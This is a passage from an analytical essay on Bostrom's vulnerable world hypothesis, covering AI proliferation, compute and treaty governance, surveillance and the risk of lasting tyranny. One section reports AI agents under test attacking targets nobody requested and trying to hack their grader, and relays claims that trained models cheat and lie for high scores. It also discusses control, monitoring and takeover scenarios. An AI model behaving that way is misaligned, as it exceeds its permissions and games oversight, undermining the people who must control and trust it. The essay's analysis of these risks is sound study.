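AI could also be a Type-0 case, since developers who trusted one another completely might still launch a system with a hidden flaw. Soon after Bostrom's paper, Critch and Krueger (2020) drew similar distinctions in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They were concerned with AI that is both "misaligned", meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, and "prepotent", roughly meaning that its effects would be too large for humanity to stop. The ways they list that people might come to deploy such a system include unrecognized misalignment, uncoordinated development and deliberate choice, which correspond fairly well to Type-0, Type-2a and Type-1 respectively.

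The types of vulnerability need different remedies. If the danger is that too many people have a capable model, developers and governments have to control its spread by guarding it against theft, screening users and restricting release. If the danger is a race, controls on the public do nothing, and the few leading developers and states need an agreement that lets each verify the others' compliance. Controls on the spread of AI can even worsen a race. A government that moved all advanced AI development into its own guarded laboratories would keep it away from terrorists, but would probably alarm every rival government.

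### Chips and weights

Anyone could find the glass, metal and batteries in "easy nukes". Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, is much harder to make. It resembles plutonium more than glass because training it requires thousands of specialized chips in large data centres. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery 2024), a Cambridge dissertation, calls regulation based on this fact the "Big Compute" paradigm ("compute" is the computing power used to train or run a model). Regulators have only a few developers to watch, and the amount of compute gives them a rough forecast of a model's abilities before its training is complete. Governments can also detect and count the chips, which are physical objects made by a very concentrated supply chain.

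Kembery argues that this may not last. He cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of ability halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. Over five years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 140, though the interval allows anything from 25 to 2,600. He also cites a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimates that the cost falls about a thousandfold over five years. This fall is larger, presumably because chips also get cheaper. At that rate, a model that cost $50 million to train would cost $50,000 five years later. If a dangerous level of ability exists, one company may reach it first, but thousands of organizations could afford it within a few years.

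A developer can bring this about much faster by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the file once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas it could shut down an online service. Releasing weights is therefore the closest that AI comes to the ball that people cannot put back in the urn, and the decision to release them matters far more than any later decision about the model.

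Kembery thinks small and open models have benefits, such as low cost and the privacy of running on a person's own device, and he does not conclude that governments should suppress them. He warns that overregulation based on scarce evidence could concentrate power and damage liberal values. He would have governments and companies control access to models, oversee computing spread across many smaller sites, and protect sensitive information, though he admits that these measures all have limits.

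His figures create a problem for any law that sets a fixed limit on training compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halves every 8.4 months, the limit has to fall at the same rate, to less than 1 per cent of its original level after five years. Inspectors might begin with a few dozen very large data centres, but later they would have to inspect ordinary commercial ones, and eventually perhaps privately owned machines. This would bring the system much closer to the surveillance Bostrom described. To avoid this, the regime would also have to restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

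### What the proposals would have governments do

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Its principles come partly from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out MIRI's version of the argument. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while people kept access to today's safe applications. The parties would not trust one another, so much of the agreement concerns verification. Dangerous research includes any work that advances towards superintelligence and any work that would make the agreement harder to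 verify. The second category makes sense, since inspecting large clusters of chips would be pointless if a new algorithm let a small cluster do the same work. But it is also the part most like preventive policing, because a research idea can exist on a laptop or in somebody's head and is harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

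Barnett and Scher favor building the capacity to halt dangerous AI activities before anyone agrees to use it. Their proposed "Off Switch" consists of the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor these activities and restrict them on demand. Bostrom similarly suggests that governments build surveillance capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. But an Off Switch would mostly monitor chips and AI projects, so a government that abused it would gain much less power over ordinary people than one that abused a network of cameras in everyone's home.

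One paper compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates how risky each would be. The risks include "loss of control", in which misaligned AI disempowers humanity, and "bad lock-in", in which harmful conditions become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario in Barnett and Scher | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
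| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop frontier AI, and later use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies continue with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | States slow one another by threatening to wreck rival projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

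These ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt. They presumably rated it well on the assumption that it works, though they admit that it would be difficult to implement. The US National Project is close to the dominant superpower that would have satisfied Bostrom's argument. Barnett and Scher think it would do well against misuse, the Type-1 danger, and badly on everything else. Even the halt gets only a medium rating for lock-in.

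In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose relying on deterrence between states. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", any state that aggressively sought to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project through covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on its data centres. They say the AI superpowers are already in this position. They would also use nonproliferation to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors, and have each state use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces.

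Deterrence through threats of sabotage answers both the Type-1 and the Type-2a danger without any authority above states, so the world would stay in the semi-anarchic default condition. Barnett and Scher doubt that it would be stable. States would have to be able to monitor and damage one another's projects. This is plausible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but it may not remain so. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival governments in, and that balance looks hard to achieve. The threat of preventive sabotage also gives governments a reason to attack early in a crisis, as in the "safe first strike" scenario.

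### When the actors are AI agents

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people, but a newer worry is that AI systems may themselves become numerous actors with unwanted aims. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

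The incident fits Type-1 poorly. Type-1 dangers come from very rare people with extreme motives, but these agents acted together as a swarm, and it is not very surprising that systems trained to score well tried to hack the grader. Type-2b, where common incentives lead a great many actors into harmful behaviour, is a closer match, though still an imperfect one because the agents cooperated, unlike Bostrom's polluters.

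The arithmetic for human attackers assumed that each person decides independently. Copies of a model have the same weights, so if one copy tends to break out in a certain situation, many others probably do as well. Suppose, to simplify, that a model has a 1 per cent chance of carrying such a tendency and that every copy would then act on it. The chance of an outbreak is 1 per cent whether there are a thousand copies or a billion, but an outbreak would involve all of them. If the developer found the flaw before making the copies, the danger would disappear. Monitoring for this kind of risk should therefore focus on the laboratory, at least until somebody releases or steals the weights.

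Changing motives also looks more promising for AI than it did for the apocalyptic residual, because developers can retrain a model. It is not clear that retraining works well enough. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In three public lectures in November 2026, speaking for himself, he argued that current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he does not think anyone can yet rely on any of the available fixes.

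Christiano also thinks that the Hugging Face attack developed in almost the same way as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. These differences are large, and one incident does not show that later agents would develop such motives. Amodei worries that even without them, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could, within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is less than 1 per cent of one year's world output, far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Amodei expects the potential damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

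### The calls to slow down in 2026

The incident was one of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind and saying that AI companies must slow down. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly does the work of building its successors. He thinks this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. His reasons concern what AI systems might do and how companies behave under competition rather than malicious people, although he also lists misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among AI's risks.

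Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

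The proposal mostly treats AI as a Type-2a problem, since a company that slows down alone may lose ground. Its case for delay rests on differential technological development. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, or making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. He now thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

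OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also admit independent evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would limit the spread of those capabilities but leave the AI race as it is. It also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came out of a company's own testing.

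Christiano's argument is closer in form to the vulnerable world hypothesis. He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the chance would be about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he says any such number is subjective. The hypothesis makes a stronger claim, that devastation is *extremely* likely by default, but slowing down can be justified without it. Christiano would probably slow down now, until there is enough security, governance and risk management to be able to brake later, when it matters most. Bostrom likewise argued that institutions take longer to build than a danger may take to appear. But Christiano's remedies include transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and his black ball is the AI system itself, so the people to monitor are its developers.

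Amodei had made the same complaint about timing earlier in the year. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines possible legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. It still treats a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. It also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. It argues that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices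 can make those risks very small.

This is compatible with Bostrom's urn, where the colour of each ball is already fixed, because his black balls cause destruction only by default. He too thinks that the outcome depends on what people do. They disagree more about how many people have to do the right thing. Amodei relies partly on a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers, and its competitors copy its practices. Bostrom's objection to relying on caution applies here, since one careful developer protects nobody if careless ones follow. By turning to legislation, Amodei concedes part of this objection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He thinks that even the standards Anthropic holds up as the top are woefully inadequate.

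None of this is strong global governance in Bostrom's sense, because no authority could bind a state that refused. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supported restricting China's access to advanced chips. President Trump rejected the slowdown, and a Chinese state newspaper called it an attempt to curb China's AI, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The two countries have since agreed to talk about AI incidents.

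### AI as the monitor

The High-tech Panopticon depends on AI because no state could employ enough people to watch everybody. Language models have made one part of the job, checking transcripts of what people say, very cheap. Suppose a person speaks 16,000 words a day, or 7 to 8 million tokens a year (tokens are the word fragments that models process). If a small model reads a million tokens for ten cents, checking everything that person says costs less than a dollar a year, and checking everybody on Earth costs about $6 billion a year. This estimate excludes microphones, transmission and transcription, and video would cost far more to check. Monitoring speech would also miss somebody who prepared an attack alone and said nothing about it.

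AI surveillance is already common, though in much more limited forms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) summarizes work by the political scientist Steven Feldstein, who found countries using it in every major region of the world, from closed autocracies to advanced democracies. Ethical and legal safeguards have developed more slowly. Private companies build many of the components, and their heavy use of such tools has made people more used to being watched. These trends give some support to Bostrom's suggestion that societies could drift towards full surveillance.

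Someone can fear that AI is a black ball without supporting its use for surveillance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He described China as already operating a high-tech surveillance state, but he also worries about democracies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he wants laws to protect civil liberties, a very cautious approach to surveillance technology, and guardrails on everyone, including the "good" actors who keep the "bad" ones in check.

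AI could also monitor other AI. People cannot read everything that thousands of agents write to one another, so developers will need software to do it. This raises few of the privacy objections that apply to watching people. But agents may attack whatever evaluates them, as the agents' attempt to hack their grader at Hugging Face shows. The monitoring software would therefore have to be out of their reach, and would preferably use a different model, since a copy of the same one might share its faults.

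### AI as the governor

Bostrom's singleton can take any form, so a very capable AI could be one, or could make one government so powerful that it became one. The US National Project, which Barnett and Scher describe, is a plan of the second kind, based on ideas from Amodei and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The United States would reach advanced AI first, turn its lead into a decisive advantage over everybody else, and then control AI development worldwide. It would have to avoid war, theft of the technology, loss of control over its own systems and a power grab at home. Barnett and Scher consider this unacceptably dangerous. However, one of their roughly 400 research questions is what minimum of intervention, such as AI-enabled surveillance, would keep the world stable. This is in one respect more useful than Bostrom's question of what would protect against nearly every black ball, because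 it asks how little would be enough.

In 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that safe and powerful AI could in principle automate many preventive measures against other catastrophes. They included "existential safety systems" among the objectives that many stakeholders might share. They also warned that careless or premature deployment could undo the benefits of any of the research they recommended. Torres goes much further, proposing a global authority run by a friendly superintelligence.

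A superintelligence that enforced safety might be a good defense against an engineered pathogen, but it could not protect the world from the danger of its own development. Its makers would have to solve alignment first, and they would have the least time to do so if they were racing one another.

Even an AI that obeyed its operators could be dangerous. In a note, Bostrom imagines rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today a ruler who tried this would usually provoke a revolt and wreck the economy. A centralized AI police force that could suppress any resistance, and robots that could replace the workers, would remove both restraints. If several regimes did this, their combined victims could reach the threshold for devastation, and he counts this as a special case of Type-2a. He thinks the incentive to kill would also weaken in many such scenarios,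 because the police force would keep the ruler safe anyway and an automated economy could give everyone a high standard of living for a small share of national income. But people's survival would still depend on the ruler's choice, and they could not resist if he changed his mind.

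## The objection that the remedy would bring lasting tyranny

The gravest objection to Bostrom's remedy is that a tyranny backed by universal surveillance and a world government might never end, whereas most of the worst tyrannies in history have ended. This is usually called stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian order that nobody can overthrow, reform or outcompete. It would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition.

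The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), eleven years before Bostrom's paper. Bostrom edited the book with the astronomer Milan Ćirković and corresponded with Caplan about the argument.

### Why the totalitarian states of the last century ended

By the figures Caplan uses, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, including about 65 million in Maoist China, 25 million under the Nazis and 20 million in the Soviet Union. None of the three kept up that brutality for more than a few decades. Caplan thinks this was mostly luck rather than something inherent in the system.

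The Nazis fell only because they lost a war, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Their regimes were most secure while they were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that reform came because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to totalitarian policies, not because they could no longer sustain them. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng let peasants farm for themselves, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that got out of control. Caplan thinks the Politburo could have avoided the Soviet collapse by considering only hard-liners for the leadership in 1985.

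Leaders like these lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials saw this best because they travelled. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from others and falls behind, until its neighbours can remove it at little risk. A regime therefore has to choose between demoralizing its future leaders and growing dangerously weak. Caplan admits that he has few cases to go on, since the fall of the Soviet bloc is basically a single data point.

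Bostrom's remedy would help a totalitarian regime survive in two ways. Sceptics can rise through a ruling party only by hiding their doubts, and universal surveillance would make that much harder. A global regime would also leave no freer country for people to envy.

### What people could no longer hide

Opposition usually starts with a few people who trust one another and talk in private. In his memoirs, Gorbachev recalled telling his wife, on the night before the Politburo chose him, that "we can't go on living like this". They were walking in the garden, where they had their serious conversations because they assumed their house had microphones. If he had been wearing one of Bostrom's "freedom tags", it would have recorded the remark, and a suspicious colleague could have played it back before the vote.

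Caplan himself doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. He pointed out that the Soviet regime after Stalin kept a whole nation afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to such a regime is secret sceptics inside the party, and he thought ordinary surveillance would do little to expose them. He worried more about brain scans that could screen party members, drugs or genetic selection that could make people docile, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

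That was a reasonable view in 2008, before software could infer from an official's words what he thinks of the government. Such software does part of what Caplan imagined brain scans doing. His reasoning now supports the fear he set aside, although nobody has shown that such inferences would be accurate enough to catch a careful official.

Bostrom can reply that his argument covers only acts that nearly everybody strongly condemns, such as mass murder. But large majorities have also condemned harmless people. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 98 per cent of Nigerians said that society should not accept homosexuality. The Mattachine Society, an early American gay rights group, began in 1950 with secret cells because gay sex was then a crime in every state. It could not have started under a system that caught almost everyone who did what most people strongly condemned. Bostrom also wants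 a majority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" to share the disapproval, which gives more say to people who already have power. Any such limit would exist only in the rules for using the system, so a new government could change it and keep the same cameras.

### Evidence on surveillance and the survival of regimes

The best evidence on whether facial recognition suppresses unrest comes from China. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government procurement contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Fine weather increased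 unrest less in places that had already invested in the technology.

This is good evidence that the technology suppresses protest and that officials buy it partly for that purpose. It is weaker evidence that the technology helps governments survive, because the Chinese government was in no danger of falling in those years. News reports are also an imperfect measure of protest, since the places that bought cameras may also have become better at censoring news, which would make them look calmer than they were.

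Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found in "The Digital Dictators" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020) that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had on average used significantly more digital repression than those that fell. The typical dictatorship had been in power for about ten years in the period from 1946 to 2000, and for nearly 25 years in the period since. These comparisons do not show that the technology was the cause. Rich, well-organized dictatorships can afford more of it and would probably last longer even without it. The average age of dictatorships also rises automatically when fewer new ones begin.

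East Germany is a counterexample to the claim that mass surveillance makes tyranny last. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers, or roughly one person in sixty, yet the state fell within weeks. Hungary had opened its border to Austria that year, and Gorbachev would not send troops to save the regime. This fits Caplan's view that the outside world matters more to a regime's survival than how closely it watches its people. But the Stasi relied on paper files and human readers, and a regime without those limits might last longer.

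Surveys in China give some idea of how much opposition people hide. In a study published in *The China Quarterly* in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick asked Chinese citizens about the Communist Party. When they asked directly, more than 90 per cent expressed support. They also used a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing what they think. Respondents see a list of statements and report only how many they agree with. A random half also see the sensitive statement, so the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. This method put support at between 50 and 70 per cent. The experiments also suggested that fear of repression keeps about 40 per cent of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

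Surveillance can also make people in democracies more careful. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance. Readership fell abruptly, by at least a fifth, although reading the articles was legal. People had only just heard about the surveillance, so the effect might fade as they got used to it. It might also grow if monitoring became as complete as in the system Bostrom describes.

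The economist Timur Kuran has argued that the revolutions of 1989 surprised everyone because people had hidden their views from one another as well as from the state. Once a few showed their opposition, many others discovered that they were not alone. This secrecy also hurt the rulers, who did not know how much people disliked them. Under a High-tech Panopticon, the rulers would know this, but citizens would still have to guess one another's views.

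### A government with no neighbours

Caplan thinks movement towards world government is the most dangerous political development of all, for much the same reason that Bostrom gave when he warned of a singleton going bad. A worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind any rival, and its dissidents would have nowhere to flee. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* extends the argument to bad policies of every kind, since people could not "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled everywhere.

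Lasting tyranny may not require a formal world government. Caplan also thinks totalitarianism would be more stable in a world like Orwell's *1984*, where a few totalitarian states rule the planet and no citizen has a better country to compare with his own. Bostrom's "delinquent" state, which refuses to watch its citizens, is the kind of country a dissident elsewhere would want to escape to. The remedy would therefore deliberately eliminate such refuges, even if two hundred separate governments survived.

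Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25 per cent if it fell to one. He also thought that cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would raise the risk to 10 per cent if governments regulated it extensively, but lower it to 3 per cent if parents were free to use it as they liked.

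Much of the contrast between 0.1 and 25 per cent comes from the definitions, so it is weaker evidence against world government than it looks. A totalitarian *world* government could hardly exist while there were still as many independent countries as today, so the first figure had to be close to zero. The second figure is the informative one, and it amounts to a judgement that about one world government in four would become totalitarian for a thousand years. It also implies that Caplan put the chance of the world having a single government in that period at no more than 20 per cent, since a quarter of anything larger would exceed his total of 5 per cent.

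He called his estimates guesswork, and other people's are lower. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives a rough estimate of below 1 per cent. A regime that wanted to make its rule permanent would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. The article still warns that totalitarians could capture the institutions that states build to control dangerous technologies.

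Small risks add up if nobody can undo the result. Suppose a world government had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of falling to a faction that nobody could ever remove. The chance of this within a thousand years would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Keeping it to Caplan's 25 per cent would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,500. This is the reasoning behind the vulnerable world hypothesis, applied to governments. In a world of many countries, a faction that captured one would normally lose it again, because its neighbours would outlast it. The calculation depends on the assumption that the capture is irreversible, which no government has ever been in a position to test.

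In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. This is possible, because an existing world government could stop a would-be conqueror. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, so a democratic start does little to reassure him. He worries about the "modest probability" that it would later turn totalitarian, with no free country left to act as a safety valve.

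### Powers that outlast their emergency

Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that later officials might misuse cameras in every home out of "panic, malice, or a misguided confidence" in their own secret judgement of the public good. Only malice is wicked, which makes turnkey totalitarianism harder to guard against than a coup, because decent officials might activate the system if they felt sure that they were preventing a massacre.

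One well-known precedent is the population register that the Netherlands kept before the Second World War. It was unusually complete and recorded people's religion, though it was kept for ordinary administrative purposes. The German occupiers used it to find Jews. About three-quarters of Dutch Jews died, compared with about a quarter of the Jews in France. The register certainly helped the killers, though historians also attribute the difference to other factors, including the terrain and the type of occupation government.

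In Germany, Article 48 of the Weimar constitution allowed the president to suspend civil liberties to restore public order. Its drafters meant it to protect the republic. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, President Hindenburg used it at Hitler's request to issue a decree suspending freedom of speech and assembly and the privacy of letters and telephone calls. The decree remained in force until 1945.

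The economic historian Robert Higgs described a milder version in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that American government grew in each great crisis of the twentieth century and then shrank only part of the way back, a pattern he called a ratchet. But democracies do sometimes abolish crisis measures. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and kept them for nearly seven years after the war, until public irritation and a court case over a motorist who refused to show his card helped end them. The British had a free press, independent judges and elections, and they could see that Americans managed without such cards. A world with a single system of monitoring would have no outside example of life without it.

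Bostrom's best reply is that a careful system built in calm times may prevent a worse one built in panic. The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 gives him some support. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened the government's surveillance powers, within seven weeks and with very little debate. A government seems unlikely to draft careful safeguards in the days after a city is destroyed.

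The reply is weak because it assumes that the system's safeguards would last once a crisis began. A frightened government that already had a network of cameras and microphones would not need to build a worse one. It could suspend the safeguards, much as Hindenburg suspended the guarantees of the constitution. The early project prevents the later one only if its safeguards can survive the panic, and Bostrom does not show that they could. He allows that someone might subvert a well-intentioned project while carrying it out, or that its flaws might become apparent only after a period of normal operation. He adds that even if the project raised the risk of totalitarianism on balance, the protection might be worth it. That position is coherent, but it accepts the danger instead of answering the objection.

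### Whether repression would produce more attackers

Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism helps to create the apocalyptic residual, so Bostrom's remedy could increase the danger it is supposed to contain. This objection would matter even to someone who cared only about preventing mass destruction. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth.

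Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilization if they could. Some absorb the regime's contempt for life, as in the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!", and others become so disillusioned with the world that they lose all empathy. He fears a vicious circle in which gradual increases in surveillance and global policing lead to totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and so seems to justify still more surveillance. His remedy is to limit totalitarian movements and deradicalize people. He expects those who began by opposing a tyranny to be easier to win back.

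He argues from a novel and from theories of totalitarianism, and offers no data. The novel only partly supports his argument, because Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity through radical environmentalism, not tyranny. Aum Shinrikyo, the real group that came closest to Bostrom's example, recruited in a free and prosperous Japan.

Research on repression supports part of his claim. In "Does State Repression Spark Protests?", Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski (2022) used formerly secret files from communist Poland to compare communities with more and fewer secret police officers. To isolate the effect of surveillance, they relied on how priests who secretly worked for the police were assigned to communities. Communities under closer surveillance organized more protests, because surveillance made people angry and gave them a reason to show where they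 stood. However, these communities also engaged in less sabotage, which is discouraging for Ćirković's argument because saboteurs resemble the apocalyptic residual more closely than protesters do.

The net effect also depends on what share of attackers the police stop. Suppose repression multiplies the number of would-be attackers by *m*, and the police stop a fraction *s* of them. The number who get through is *m*(1 − *s*) times what it would have been without repression or policing. If the police stop half of the attackers, repression cancels the benefit by doubling their number. If the police stop 999 in every thousand, repression would have to multiply the number by a thousand. Bostrom's near-perfect system could therefore still reduce attacks despite a strong Ye Wenjie effect, while an incomplete or less competent system might do net harm.

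The transition to Bostrom's system would be the dangerous period. Alberto Abadie's "Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism" (2006) found that countries with an intermediate level of political freedom suffered more terrorism than either the freest or the most authoritarian. A free country that built the system would probably have to pass through that intermediate level.

The arithmetic also leaves out people who work for the state. Ye sent her message from a secret military base, which employed her because she was brilliant. A police state needs scientists, and it has to let some of them near dangerous equipment. Such a state may also be worse at avoiding accidents. Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Totalitarian regimes can do very well at problems that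 yield to brute force, as Stalin did in developing the atomic bomb quickly. But they are poor at noticing hidden flaws, which is what matters in a Type-0 vulnerability. In a note, Bostrom accepts that leaders with great surveillance powers might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions of this kind.

Ćirković proposes that, before resorting to anything like the Panopticon, researchers map the possible technologies and their connections so that people can identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who does not need to monitor every part because he knows which ones are likely to fail. But the map would be as useful to anyone who wanted a black ball as to governments trying to avoid one.

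### Who speaks for humanity

The objections so far concern what rulers could do with a system of global surveillance and preventive governance. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, examine an earlier stage, when somebody announces that humanity is in danger. They were responding to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who wanted governments to treat threats to human survival as security matters in their own right. They start from securitization theory, which holds that when leaders successfully present something as a threat to the existence of a thing people value, they gain permission to use measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

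Citizens can dispute a claim that their country is under threat, but nobody has the standing to speak for all of humanity, and Hobson and Corry expect the most powerful states to do so. They warn that "existential security" could become the practice of a "global security elite" acting within the existing hierarchy of states. They point out that people who spoke for humanity and civilization in the past excluded those they called savages, and that liberal states have justified wars as protecting human life.

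They also distinguish a threat, which leads directly to harm, from a risk, which is only a condition that makes harm possible. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does. A risk never ends, so the powers governments justify by it can spread to everything and last indefinitely. They regard "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" as the most dramatic example so far of where this leads, which is surveillance of the entire planet and global policing that acts before anyone has done anything.

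Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the danger. He is right about the logic of Bostrom's paper, but Hobson and Corry are concerned with who measures the danger. The paper gives them reason to worry, since a single superpower acting without legitimacy would meet its conditions. This can go wrong, as it did when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

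The weakness of Hobson and Corry's argument is that it applies to both true and false warnings. Leaders can exploit a real danger, so the possibility that they will exploit one is not evidence that it is unreal. They also say little about what anyone should do if a pathogen like the one in Bostrom's example became available to everyone.

### Thiel's version

Caplan warned in 2008 that "overblown doomsday worries" could be used to justify a world government and so lead to totalitarianism, a worse catastrophe. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, has made a religious version of this argument famous. In his version, the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, takes over the world by promising to save it from destruction.

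Thiel has cited Bostrom several times. WORLD's opinion column *A remarkable word of warning* reported that he quoted Bostrom as an advocate of strictly policed global governance. Thiel also recorded an interview in October 2024, which the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* presents. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Apocalypse Now*, his host read out a passage on the need for effective global governance and attributed it to "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Thiel equated the old slogan "one world or none" with a choice between the Antichrist and Armageddon.

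Thiel went further in a series of private lectures in September 2025, recordings of which leaked. In the first, as quoted in Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025), he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Reason (2025) reported that in the second he named Bostrom, the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". In the third, he said that he could give many rational reasons against a one-world state, but that only a religious argument could inspire the proper response.

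The charge of wanting to stop research doesn't fit Bostrom well, since he opposes permanent stagnation and wrote that surveillance and global governance together would make it "safe to continue scientific and technological development". It fits people who call for a halt to advanced AI much better, though they would stop only one kind of research.

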